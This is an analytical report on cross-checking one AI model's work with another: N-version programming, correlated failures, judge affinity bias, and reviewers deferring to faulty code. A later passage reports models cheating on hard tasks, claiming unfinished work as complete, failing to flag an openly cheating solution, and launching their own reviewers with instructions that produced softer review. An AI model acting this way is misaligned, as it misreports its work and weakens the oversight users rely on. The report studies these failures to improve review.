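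Su and Cardie's results are another hint that models share more than good judgement. When a model correctly called a question ambiguous, they compared its explanation with human annotations. Almost all of the ten models, which came from three families, attributed ambiguity too often to names shared by several people or things and too rarely to scope. For example, the answer to a question about where fighting took place in the First World War could be a continent, a front or a single battle. If the models were simply reasoning as people do, their explanations should not all differ from the human ones in the same direction. However, GPT-5 sorted the models' explanations into categories, so its sorting may have produced some of the shared pattern.

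## What a second, separately written version is worth

The most direct way to check one model with another is to give both the same specification, let each write its own program, and compare what the programs do. A script can run both on the same inputs and list the differences, so nobody has to judge which program looks better. Engineers who build critical software have long used a version of this method, called N-version programming. Several teams write the same program separately, and the system runs every version on each input and chooses the output by vote.

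Some systems compare versions without voting. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes the Airbus A310's control system for wing slats and flaps, which ran two programs and disconnected if their outputs differed by more than a set amount. Swedish State Railways turned signals red when its two programs disagreed. A comparison brings the disagreement to somebody's attention instead of discarding the minority's answer, as a vote does. Neither method catches a mistake that every version makes in the same way.

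### Twenty-seven programmers and one specification

Supporters of N-version programming assumed that separately written versions would fail independently. Two versions that each fail on one input in a thousand would then fail together on about one in a million. Knight and Leveson tested this with 27 students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine. Each student worked alone, from the same specification, to write a program for a simple anti-missile system. The program had to check radar data against 15 conditions, most of them geometric, and decide whether to launch an interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million more tests and compared their outputs with a reference program's.

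The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of the tests. But at least two programs failed on 1,255 of the tests, and eight failed on two of those. If the failures had been unrelated, the individual failure rates would have led to only about 126 tests on which two or more programs failed. Programs from both universities contained the common faults, and the student with the most experience of real-time programming made several of them.

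Most of the shared faults that Knight and Leveson describe are mathematical errors. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which can give a different answer in borderline cases when the arithmetic has limited precision. Three points lie on a straight line when the angle they form is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student checked only one of these.

Gaps in the specification seem to have played little part in the common faults. An earlier project had run into ambiguities in the document, and Knight and Leveson rewrote it to remove them. The students could also email questions, and if a question exposed a general flaw, everyone received the answer. In Knight and Leveson's opinion, none of the common faults involved an ambiguity or omission. Their experiment therefore shows how often separate authors share errors when the specification has few gaps left, not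 how often they fill a gap in the same way.

Some supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused these critics of misdescribing it. But a mathematical argument from the same period makes the result unsurprising.

### Why separate authors fail together

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that separate authors will produce coincident failures whenever some inputs cause more versions to fail than others do. Imagine all the versions that a population of authors might write. Let θ(*x*) be the share of them that fail on input *x*, and let *p* be the average of θ(*x*) over the inputs that occur in use. The argument has three steps:

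1. A version picked at random fails on input *x* with probability θ(*x*).
2. Two versions picked separately both fail on *x* with probability θ(*x*)².
3. The chance that both fail on a random input is the average of θ(*x*)², which always equals the square of the average plus the variance.

In symbols,

P(both fail) = *p*² + Var(θ)

If the two versions failed independently, the probability that both fail on the same input would be *p*² alone. The variance is zero only if every input is equally likely to cause a failure, which Eckhardt and Lee consider unlikely in most applications.

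Suppose that 10% of inputs fall in a gap where 90% of versions follow a reading that the user didn't intend. On each of the other inputs, 1% of versions fail. Then

*p* = 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.099

P(both fail) = 0.1 × 0.9² + 0.9 × 0.01² ≈ 0.081

Each version fails on 9.9% of inputs. If failures were independent, two versions would fail together on about 1.0% of inputs (0.099²), but they do so on 8.1%. When one version is wrong, the other is also wrong about 82% of the time. In the mixed-list task, the gap would be the lists whose largest number is a decimal, because both readings give the same result for all other lists.

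This calculation doesn't depend on shared training. Human programmers would fail together just as often if nine in ten of them chose the unintended reading. So a high rate of coincident failure between models doesn't by itself show that similar training caused it. Training matters if it changes how often models choose the unintended reading. If only 60% of people would choose it, compared with 90% of models, two people would both miss the gap 36% of the time and two models 81% of the time.

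Voting barely changes the failure rate in this example. One version fails on 9.90% of inputs, a vote among three on 9.75%, and a vote among five on 9.92%. The vote removes nearly all of the scattered 1% failures, but most versions are wrong inside the gap, so adding voters makes a wrong result there more likely. Eckhardt and Lee proved that voting reduces failures on average, or at least does no harm, if no input causes more than half of the versions to fail. Even then, assuming independence can exaggerate the benefit. In one of their examples, no input causes more than 10% of the versions to fail, but it takes 17 versions to get the failure rate below one in a billion, compared with five if failures were independent.

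Eckhardt and Lee count two wrong outputs as a joint failure even when the outputs differ. A user who compares the outputs would notice the disagreement, so joint failures would go unnoticed on at most 8.1% of inputs.

### Versions with different weak spots

Both versions in Eckhardt and Lee's model come from the same population. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to versions that come from different methods of development. If methods A and B each have their own θ, the chance of a joint failure becomes

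P(both fail) = *p*_A × *p*_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance is positive if the two methods tend to fail on the same inputs, and negative if they tend to fail on different ones. When it is negative, two versions, one from each method, fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. For example, suppose there are two gaps, each covering 10% of inputs. On an input in the first gap, 90% of method A's versions fail, and on any other input 1% do. Method B has the same failure rates, but with the 90% rate in the second gap.

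| Two versions | Each fails | Both fail |
|---|---|---|
| Independent failures | 9.9% | 1.0% |
| Weak in the same gap | 9.9% | 8.1% |
| Weak in different gaps | 9.9% | 0.2% |

A second model family is most useful for cross-checking when its defaults differ from the first family's where the first tends to be wrong. Choosing a model from a different developer doesn't guarantee this. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines a related trade-off: debugging makes each version more reliable but may also make the versions less diverse. Developers who train their models on similar coding tests might create the same problem.

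In practice, the covariance is hard to measure. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, found clear evidence that separate versions improve reliability to some degree, but no agreement on how much. They also point out that deciding whether an output is a failure typically requires a specification complete enough to judge every possible output, which an underspecified task doesn't have.

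### Coding agents repeat the experiment

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the 1986 specification to coding agents, using 23 models in five harnesses. The models included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.6 Plus. Each model tried to write the program in Python, Rust and Pascal, for 69 attempts. The 48 programs that passed 200 tests were then run on a million tests.

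| | Students, 1986 | Coding agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Programs in the main test | 27 | 48 |
| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Failures of the worst program | 9,656 | 10,469 |
| Tests on which at least two programs failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| Number expected under independence | about 126 | 115 |

The table shows that the agents' failures were far from independent. We can't tell from it whether models are more alike than students, because the expected count also depends on the number of programs and their individual failure rates.

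The failures were also highly concentrated. The published totals fit a pattern in which 18 of the 48 programs fail on the same 419 tests and two others share ten more failures. This pattern reproduces the number of coincident failures, the number of three-program groups whose vote fails and the average number of failures per group. Switching harness or language did little to prevent shared failures. Among pairs in which both programs failed at least once, 65% of those from the same harness failed on exactly the same tests, compared with 55% of those from different harnesses and 55% of those in different languages.

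#### A mistake in geometry

Ron and colleagues claim that most of the errors came from weaknesses in the specification, but their own analysis of the faults suggests a different cause. The main fault affects two conditions that test whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many programs calculated the circumcircle, which passes through all three points, when they needed the smallest circle that contains them.

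For a flat triangle, the two circles can differ greatly. The points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1) fit inside a circle of radius 5, but their circumcircle has a radius of 13. If the limit is 6, a program that uses the circumcircle wrongly reports that the points don't fit. Under the specification, the program must check whether a circle can contain the points, so using the circumcircle is a geometric error and not another valid reading.

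This mistake accounts for 419 of the 429 coincident failures, all of them shared among the Rust programs, which failed only on these two conditions. Ron and colleagues identify a real ambiguity in two other conditions, which a programmer could implement by comparing either of two related angles. The choice makes no difference in exact arithmetic, but under the specification's rounding rules it changed some borderline results and caused programs by Gemini 3.1 Pro to fail. Most of the remaining faults were ordinary errors, such as measuring the distance to a line segment instead of to an infinite line.

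A warning about flat triangles would probably have helped, but omitting a hint doesn't make a specification underspecified. The abstract describes the troublesome passages as "particularly hard or ambiguous", and "hard" fits the evidence much better than "ambiguous". The experiment is strong evidence that agents from different developers share a coding error, but only slight evidence that they fill gaps alike.

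#### What the vote removed

Ron and colleagues then formed all 17,296 groups of three programs and let each group vote. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group, and 68% of groups had no failures, compared with 56% of single programs. This supports their conclusion that voting can be useful even when failures are correlated.

However, most of the improvement came from faults that few programs shared. The circle mistake caused about 157 of the 387 failures, and voting reduced that only to 131. Voting removed nearly all of the other 230, most of which came from one very poor program that the other two members of its group could outvote. Voting reduced the circle failures only because fewer than half of the programs had made the mistake. If 30 of the 48 programs had made it, rather than 18, voting would have made those failures more common.

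On the same 419 tests, comparing the programs would have worked better than voting. In about 31% of the groups of three, at least two programs have the circle mistake, so the vote gives the wrong answer. All three programs have it in only about 5% of the groups. So in most of the groups where the vote fails, one program disagrees and has the right answer.

The choice of model mattered too. All 11 admitted programs from OpenAI's Codex passed every test, so a vote would not have helped a user who had chosen any of them. Ron and colleagues made one attempt per combination on a single specification, so another round might rank the harnesses differently. The specification has also been public for decades, and they note that shared training data may have influenced the results.

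### Twelve models on problems without gaps

A study with many more problems found a smaller benefit from voting. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) used 224 programming-contest problems, five languages and three prompt styles. Their twelve models included GPT-4.1-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-v3.2 and OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B, but none of the largest frontier models. They discarded programs that failed any of three basic tests, then had the remaining programs vote in groups of three or five.

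To judge the benefit, they compared the improvement from voting with the improvement that independent failures would have allowed:

effectiveness = actual gain / gain expected under independence

For example, if one program solves 88% of problems, independent voting would solve 95%, and actual voting solves 91%, then the effectiveness is 3/7, or about 0.43. The table gives the results for different kinds of group.

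| Programs in the group | Three versions | Five versions |
|---|---|---|
| All combinations | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| Same model | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| Different models | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Same programming language | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Different programming languages | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Same style of prompt | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| Different styles of prompt | 0.44 | 0.44 |

Changing the model helped most, and changing the prompt hardly mattered. One of the prompts asked for an unconventional solution, which suggests that asking for creativity doesn't reliably produce different mistakes. GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash were the pair that complemented each other best, with an effectiveness of 0.69 for groups of five. For one pair of small models, voting among five programs made the results worse. Under Eckhardt and Lee's theory, this can happen when most versions fail on the same input.

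Voting raised the average reliability from 0.88 for a single program to 0.90 for groups of three and 0.91 for groups of five. These values are hard to reconcile with the paper's program counts, which imply that about 68% of the retained programs passed every test. The comparisons between kinds of group are probably more trustworthy than the absolute values. No combination of models beat the best single model, GPT-OSS, which scored 0.98 alone. As with Codex, starting with a good model can help more than taking a vote among weaker ones.

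The independence baseline is also weak because it treats all of a problem's tests as equally difficult. In Eckhardt and Lee's model, uneven difficulty alone makes versions fail together, so part of the shortfall in benefit would probably occur with human programmers too. Nogueira and colleagues reduce this problem by measuring shared failures separately for ordinary inputs and extreme ones, such as those of the maximum size. Failures overlapped more on the extreme inputs. The difference between the same-model and different-model groups is better evidence that models have tendencies of their own, since both kinds of group faced the same problems.

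Nogueira and colleagues also inspected about 650 partly correct programs by hand. In one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most had the same fault. They relied on totals, such as the size of a grid, when the answer depended on how the values were arranged. Programs that share a fault can therefore disagree on some inputs, and comparing their outputs on those inputs would reveal that something was wrong even if a vote chose a wrong answer.

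These results measure shared errors, because the researchers chose problems with precise specifications and a single correct behaviour, and removed six that allowed several valid outputs. They argue that clear problems are the best case for diversity, and that versions that fail together here are unlikely to fail independently in messier software. That may be true of errors, but it doesn't follow for gaps in a specification. Models can diverge more when a task allows many reasonable choices. In the data-analysis experiments, they reached opposite conclusions from the same dataset.

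Nogueira and colleagues also list shared interpretations of ambiguous specifications among the reasons for the coincident failures in the 1986 experiment, although Knight and Leveson reported finding no such interpretations. We cannot tell from the original experiment or its two successors from 2026 how often separate versions are based on the same reading of a gap.

### When a disagreement exposes a gap

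Comparing versions can expose a gap in the specification only if at least one version is based on a different reading from the others. The table shows the chance that all the versions are based on an unintended reading, and the chance that most are, when the versions come from separate random draws.

| Share of versions that take the unintended reading | Number of versions | All take it | Most take it |
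|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 3 | 22% | 65% |
| 60% | 9 | 1% | 73% |
| 90% | 3 | 73% | 97% |
| 90% | 9 | 39% | 99.9% |

Adding versions makes a comparison more likely to expose the gap, but also makes a vote more likely to choose the wrong reading. A team that wants to find gaps should therefore keep the minority answers. Nine runs of one model may be worth far less than the table suggests, because repeated runs often produce the same reading.

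As with repeated runs of one model, the test inputs must be ones for which different readings of the description produce different outputs. Edge cases, such as empty lists, ties and mixed types, are more likely to reveal a difference.

Many disagreements have causes other than gaps. In the project that preceded Knight and Leveson's, harmless rounding differences made correct programs look faulty, so Knight and Leveson gave every student the same function for comparing numbers. Other disagreements come from ordinary bugs. To tell a bug from a gap, someone can take an input on which the versions differ and look for the part of the specification that determines the result. In the example of the three points and the circle, the specification determines the answer, and the program that used the circumcircle is wrong however many others agree with it. In the mixed list example, the specification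 has no rule on whether decimals count, so the question should go to the user.

An agent that manages the comparison can easily skip this step. If told to make all the versions agree, it may rewrite the minority version to match the others, and the user will never learn that there was a choice. It is safer to have the agent report the input, the different outputs and the missing rule before it changes any code.

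Agreement between two versions is most likely to hide a gap when a short description has one obvious reading that isn't what the user meant. If nine in ten versions would choose the obvious reading, two versions will disagree only 18% of the time, whoever wrote them. When they agree, the user learns almost nothing about whether the obvious reading was the intended one.

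## What a second model is worth as a reviewer

A reviewer model receives a specification and another model's work, and looks for faults in the work. It sees a finished answer before it has decided how to fill the specification's gaps itself, unlike a model writing a second version.

### Sharing a misreading or deferring to it

Suppose a model has written the largest-number function for the mixed-list task, but the user wanted the largest integer. A reviewer might approve the function because it also misreads "maximum value" as including decimals. Or the reviewer might defer to the author, accepting the reading in the code because it is defensible, even though it would have chosen integers from the description alone.

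Let *m* be the number of tasks that the author misreads, *s* the proportion of these that the reviewer misreads in the same way, and *o* the proportion of the rest to which it objects. Then

misreadings caught = *m* × (1 − *s*) × *o*

The table shows what this means if the author misreads 20 tasks out of 100.

| Reviewer shares the misreading (*s*) | Reviewer objects to the rest (*o*) | Caught out of 20 |
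|---|---|---|
| 80% | 90% | 3.6 |
| 80% | 45% | 1.8 |
| 20% | 90% | 14.4 |
| 20% | 45% | 7.2 |

A reviewer that shares 80% of the misreadings could catch at most four of the 20, even if it never deferred. Telling it to be more critical would hardly help unless this also changed how it reads the specification. Before review, 80% of the programs are correct. If neither reviewer ever objects to a correct program, that rises to 83% among the programs approved by the reviewer that catches 3.6 misreadings, and to 93% among those approved by the reviewer that catches 14.4.

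A team can find out which problem it has by asking the reviewer, in a separate conversation, what the description means before showing it any code. If the reviewer mentions only the largest number, it shares the misreading. If it says that the function should return an integer but later approves the largest-number function, it has deferred.

### Judges that make the same mistakes

The judging experiment by Goel and colleagues mainly concerns shared mistakes. They gave 39 models 8,707 difficult questions, once as multiple choice and once with free-text answers. Nine judge models then marked the free-text answers right or wrong without an answer key, so a wrong answer was likely to look right to a judge that would have given the same one.

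Judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them. As a judge, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama did better on the multiple-choice version (51% compared with 41%). Across all nine judges, the correlation between score and similarity averaged 0.84. Accuracy explains part of this, because accurate models also tend to resemble capable judges. After Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 remained. They call this affinity bias, after the tendency of human interviewers to prefer candidates like themselves. The effect was stronger in small judges but still present in the largest.

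Excluding a model from judging its own work is therefore not enough, since a judge from another company can also score that work too highly. The result is a correlation, though, and the models date from 2024.

A second experiment by the same group tested whether a model learns more from a teacher that differs from it. Small models labelled examples, and larger models trained on those labels. Training raised the larger models' average accuracy by 7.4 percentage points from 75.1%, putting them above their teachers. They gained most on tasks where teacher and student made different mistakes (a correlation of −0.85 between similarity and gain, or −0.35 after controlling for the difference in accuracy). Training on labels differs from reviewing, but in both cases the second model is most useful when it gets right what the first gets wrong.

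In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested much newer models on a task closer to filling a gap. A rubric lists criteria for scoring a piece of work, but it rarely explains exactly how good the work must be to earn each score. They had GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash score essays, dialogues and other texts that people had already rated. They also tested two "decision models", which return a probability for each permitted score without an explanation.

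On all seven sets of texts with graded scores, the models agreed with one another more than with the human ratings. Rao and Callison-Burch then took the 84 errors that one decision model, Jev, made most confidently. The three language models repeated Jev's wrong score in 96.0% of their verdicts on these, compared with the 50.3% expected if errors were independent. With a higher-priced model from each of the three developers, the figure was 94.8%. The corresponding figures for the other decision model, Perplexity's Decider, were somewhat lower, at 86.5% and 79.8%.

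Jev's most confident errors are an extreme sample, since a model is likely to be confident where a wrong answer is plausible. Across all of Jev's errors on graded scores, the language models still gave the same wrong answer more often than expected, by 19 to 34 percentage points on six sets of texts and by nine on the seventh.

One possible cause is a gap in the rubrics, because the human raters had each benchmark's instructions while the models worked from rewritten criteria that may have left out some conventions. On a set of essays by language learners, the human raters gave one of the top two levels in 36.3% of cases, but neither Jev nor any of the three language models did so in more than 4.2%. Jev and the language models may all have filled the gap with the same stricter standard. Rao and Callison-Burch treat this explanation as exploratory, and the Decider doesn't fit it, because one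 version of the Decider matched the essay ratings about as well as the raters matched one another.

The human raters had also disagreed among themselves on 62 of the 72 confident errors with several ratings, so many of these "errors" may be defensible scores. This makes the result more relevant to gaps, because the models nearly always chose the same score where people did not. Rao and Callison-Burch suggest giving the same rubrics to untrained human readers, which would help show whether the missing conventions or the models' shared training caused the agreement. The study tested none of the developers' flagship models.

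### What a similar reviewer still catches

A defender of model review can reply that much of a reviewer's work doesn't involve interpretation. Programs contain wrong facts, contradictions and forgotten cases, and a reviewer from the same family may find many of them. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) provides some support for this. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 Korean texts (code, tutorials and presentation scripts) and planted five errors in each. Claude then reviewed the texts in new sessions, as did GPT-5.4 and two older Gemini models. The table shows the percentage of planted errors that an average review found.

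| Planted error | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong fact | 48 | 58 |
| Internal inconsistency | 37 | 53 |
| No way to recover from a failure | 19 | 34 |
| Missing functionality | 19 | 21 |
| Missing handling of context | 13 | 26 |

Claude found almost half of the wrong facts in texts it had written. Claude and GPT-5.4 were both much worse at noticing what was missing. GPT-5.4 found only about a fifth of the missing functionality, even though it could see the original request in these reviews and Claude could not.

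This fits the difference between slips and misread gaps. A slip is visible in the work itself, such as two figures that don't match or a function that doesn't do what its description says, so a reviewer can find it without knowing anything about the user. But the largest-number function is consistent with the description of the mixed-list task, so a good reviewer can point out the other reading but can't tell which one the user meant. Song planted errors, not misreadings, so these rates probably overstate how well the same models would catch misread gaps.

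Song also compared pairs of reviews. One review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7% of the planted errors, while two reviews by Claude found 42.7%. The gain may have come from GPT-5.4 being the better reviewer rather than from using a second family, because two reviews by GPT-5.4 found nearly as many errors as the mixed pair (76 of 145 compared with 82), and that difference could be chance. A review by the lightweight Gemini 2.5 Flash was no better than one by Claude.

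Claude and GPT-5.4 also found many of the same errors. On average, two Claude sessions both found 52% of the errors that either one found. For one Claude session and one GPT-5.4 session, the figure was 46%, so a Claude session overlapped with a GPT-5.4 session only slightly less than with another Claude session.

Song's results may be unreliable. A program matched the reviewers' findings to the planted errors by looking for Korean keywords, and nobody checked its matches by hand. In one round, 20 of Claude's 30 reviews were in English, so the program may have undercounted the errors Claude found. Claude's results also varied from 29 to 56 errors per round, and the main comparison used its best round.

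*Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026) also suggests that reviewers share blind spots. It tested five code-review models on 150 samples. All five found something in 55 of the samples, though not necessarily the same bug. None found anything in 19, so a user who ran all five models on those samples would have learned nothing.

### Tests that repeat the mistake in the code

Deference is easier to measure when a model reviews code by writing tests. A test runs a program on an input and compares the output with an expected value, so the model has to specify what the program should do. If it takes the expected value from the existing code, the test will pass even if the code is wrong.

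Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, compared models that had seen faulty code with models that hadn't. Their experiment had four steps:

1. Five models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and two small OpenAI models, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5-mini) each wrote ten programs for every task in three benchmarks.
2. The researchers kept programs that ran but gave wrong results, discarded those with obvious faults, and chose the hardest remaining fault for each task.
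3. The models wrote tests in new sessions from the description alone, from the code alone or from both. In another condition, a model wrote the tests in the same conversation in which it had apparently just written the faulty program.
4. A set of tests detected a fault if at least one test failed on the faulty program and passed on the correct one.

Tests written from the description alone detected 25% of the faults. When the model wrote the tests after writing the faulty code in the same conversation, they detected about 14%. In new sessions, adding the code to the description lowered detection for all five models, by an average of 13 percentage points. Tests based on both the code and the description detected only about two percentage points more of the faults than tests based on the code alone.

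The tests that missed faults often ran the faulty code. Tests written from the description detected the most faults, although they often triggered fewer. This suggests that models that had seen the code chose suitable inputs but wrote the wrong expected output. For the mixed-list task, such a test would include a list containing 7.5 and expect 7.5.

Tests written without seeing the code still missed three quarters of the faults. The researchers had chosen difficult faults, so this isn't a typical rate, but it shows that withholding the code doesn't solve the whole problem. A model that reads the description the same way as the code's author will write the same wrong expectation into its tests, even if it never sees the code.

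Konstantinou and colleagues repeated the experiment with three weakened versions of the MBPP descriptions. Tests based on these still detected 11 to 14 percentage points more faults than tests based on the description and the code. But only the test writers received the weakened descriptions, so the result doesn't show how often a test repeats an author's misreading of the same gap.

*Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (Zhao, Zhou and Cohen, 2026) reports the same kind of deference in real software. The researchers gave 318 pieces of Java code with known bugs to 11 models from 2025, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet. One function should have treated texts with the same characters as equal, but it returned "false" when the texts were stored differently. A model that saw this function wrote a test that expected "false".

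The researchers then had a model describe what the code was meant to do, and gave the test writer this description instead of the code. The tests found more bugs, but only if the code was removed completely rather than left in alongside the description.

This method can work when the function's name or context shows what it is meant to do. For example, a function called "equals" should recognise two identical texts as equal. The method is less promising for a misread gap, because a model describing the largest-number function would probably write that it returns the largest number. The test writer needs the user's original request, not a summary of another model's interpretation.

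Teams also can't rely on the usual measures of test quality here. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026) reports that when models write tests from buggy code, the share of the code that the tests run is a poor predictor of whether they find the bug. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) finds that basing the tests' expected values on the written specification helps, but that people still need to check those values.

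### Whether it helps to hide the author's explanation

An author's explanation could also encourage deference, but the evidence that hiding it helps is weaker than the evidence about code. In Song's experiment, Claude reviewed text it had written and scored 28.6% in a new session and 27.1% in the original conversation, a difference that could be due to chance. The score combines the proportion of errors found with the proportion of findings that were right. The new session also hid the user's request, so any improvement may not be due only to hiding the explanation.

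Kwon (2026), in *We Fixed the Scorer First*, tested a related precaution, hiding each model family's findings from the other during a second review. Models from different families twice reviewed eight pieces of code, each with a planted defect. The system found the defect in 22 of 24 runs when the findings were hidden and in 18 of 24 when they were visible. With only eight cases, this difference could be due to chance.

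Neither experiment used a long task whose author had something to hide. Greenblatt describes such tasks in Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026), which draws mainly on his work with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. His evidence is observational, and he often used the models on unusually difficult tasks that were hard to check. He found that a separate reviewer helped, especially when he told it not to trust existing write-ups. But the author's write-up sometimes convinced the reviewer that unfinished work was complete. Runs in which the model cheated could look better to a reviewer than honest runs, because the model claimed more.

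Greenblatt also found that reviewers missed cheating much more often when they weren't told what kind to look for. In one case, he asked a model to merge several solutions and describe their differences. One solution was openly cheating, but the model didn't clearly say so until he asked, and then it did so immediately. Su and Cardie's models likewise recognised far more ambiguity when asked than they mentioned unprompted. Asking a reviewer "What does this description leave open?" is therefore likely to work better than asking "Is this code correct?"

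The model that did the work shouldn't write the review request. Greenblatt reports that when agents launched their own reviewers, they sometimes gave instructions that led to a less critical review. A fixed prompt from the user or the harness avoids this.

### Asking for the readings before showing the work

A reviewer can't defer to code it hasn't seen, so a team could first give it only the user's request and ask for the plausible readings, with the expected output for a few inputs under each. The team would then show it the code. The nearest evidence comes from Konstantinou and colleagues, who found that models detected more faults when they worked out the expected outputs without seeing the code.

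Asking for several readings might also reduce the number of misreadings that the reviewer shares. In the tests by Tang and colleagues, the GPT models did better with one list than with repeated runs. Suppose a list lowers the proportion of shared misreadings in the earlier example from 80% to 50%, and the reviewer still objects to 90% of the rest. It would then catch nine misreadings instead of 3.6. These figures are only illustrative because Tang and colleagues didn't test reviewers. Even the better lists omitted some valid answers.

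### Having the author state its assumptions

Another approach starts from the choices in the finished code. *AssumptionMiner* (Wu, 2026) presents a tool that shows a model the user's request and the generated program, and asks it to list every decision the request didn't require, with a realistic alternative to each. The user can confirm or change each decision, and the tool then rewrites only the affected parts of the program.

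In one example, the request is to find two numbers in a list that add up to a target. GPT-4o's seven-line program returns the positions of the numbers, not the numbers, stops at the first matching pair, and returns an empty list if there is none. A user who wanted the numbers could see at once from a list of assumptions that the program returns positions, but might easily miss this in the code.

Wu tested the tool on 180 programming tasks with a total of 676 reference assumptions. The score, which has a maximum of 1, combines the share of reference assumptions the tool found with the share of its own entries that were right. The best combination of open-source models scored 0.82 for identifying the right kind of assumption, such as one about error handling, but only 0.66 for identifying the specific decision. GPT-4o scored 0.81 on the stricter measure, but it had also drafted the reference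 list. All these models are old, so newer ones may do better.

In a preliminary test on 30 tasks, the tool's prompt scored 0.59, while asking a model which questions it would raise before coding scored 0.37. This comparison favours the tool, because it measures how well each method recovers the decisions in a particular program, and the questions are asked before that program exists. Still, it shows an advantage of working from the code. The tool can list "counts decimals" as a choice even if the model would have made the same choice itself, because the model only has to recognise that an alternative exists.

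A list of assumptions can still mislead if it includes arguments for them. Given Greenblatt's experience, it seems safer to list each choice and its alternative without the author's reasons for preferring one. Wu's scores measure how well the tool finds assumptions, not how often users then correct the wrong ones.

### Checking against something from the user

Most of these methods give the reviewer a better view of the same specification. Tests, examples and data from the user can supply information the specification lacks. If the user provides a list containing 3, 7.5 and 5 and says the result should be 5, the largest-number function fails, no matter how many models would have approved it.

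However, the example has to expose the difference between the two functions. Both would pass on a list without decimals, like the one in the tutorial exercise. A model can help by choosing the inputs and leaving the expected outputs to the user. Wu describes an earlier tool, TiCoder, that similarly writes tests and asks the user to confirm them.

Kwon cites a study in which models that voted on the same evidence approved 62.9% of risky proposals, compared with 22.9% when the evidence came from independent sources. A system could achieve a low approval rate by rejecting almost everything, so a low rate alone doesn't show that it is accurate. But the size of the difference suggests that the source of a checker's information can matter more than the number of models checking.

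### Putting the remaining choices to the user

Some gaps will remain that neither the specification nor the user's examples settle. These should go to the specification's owner, and how much of the owner's time they take depends on how many false alarms come with them. In Song's experiment, only 29% of GPT-5.4's findings matched a planted error, although some of the others may have been real, unplanted faults.

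Even a fairly poor reviewer can be worth using at that rate. Suppose the reviewer that catches 3.6 misreadings also raises 30 unnecessary objections. If the user spends two minutes on each objection, as in the earlier examples, the valid and unnecessary ones together take about 67 minutes. Each misread task would have needed 30 minutes of rework, so the review saves 108 minutes of rework. With the same number of unnecessary objections, the reviewer that catches 14.4 misreadings would take 89 minutes of the user's time and save 432.

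The savings disappear if the user treats approval as proof and stops checking approved programs, because the weaker reviewer has approved 16.4 misread programs. They also depend on how quickly the user can answer the reviewer's questions. A user can answer "Should a list with 3, 7.5 and 5 return 7.5 or 5?" in a few seconds, but most users would have to go back to the code to respond to "The handling of numeric types may be incorrect."
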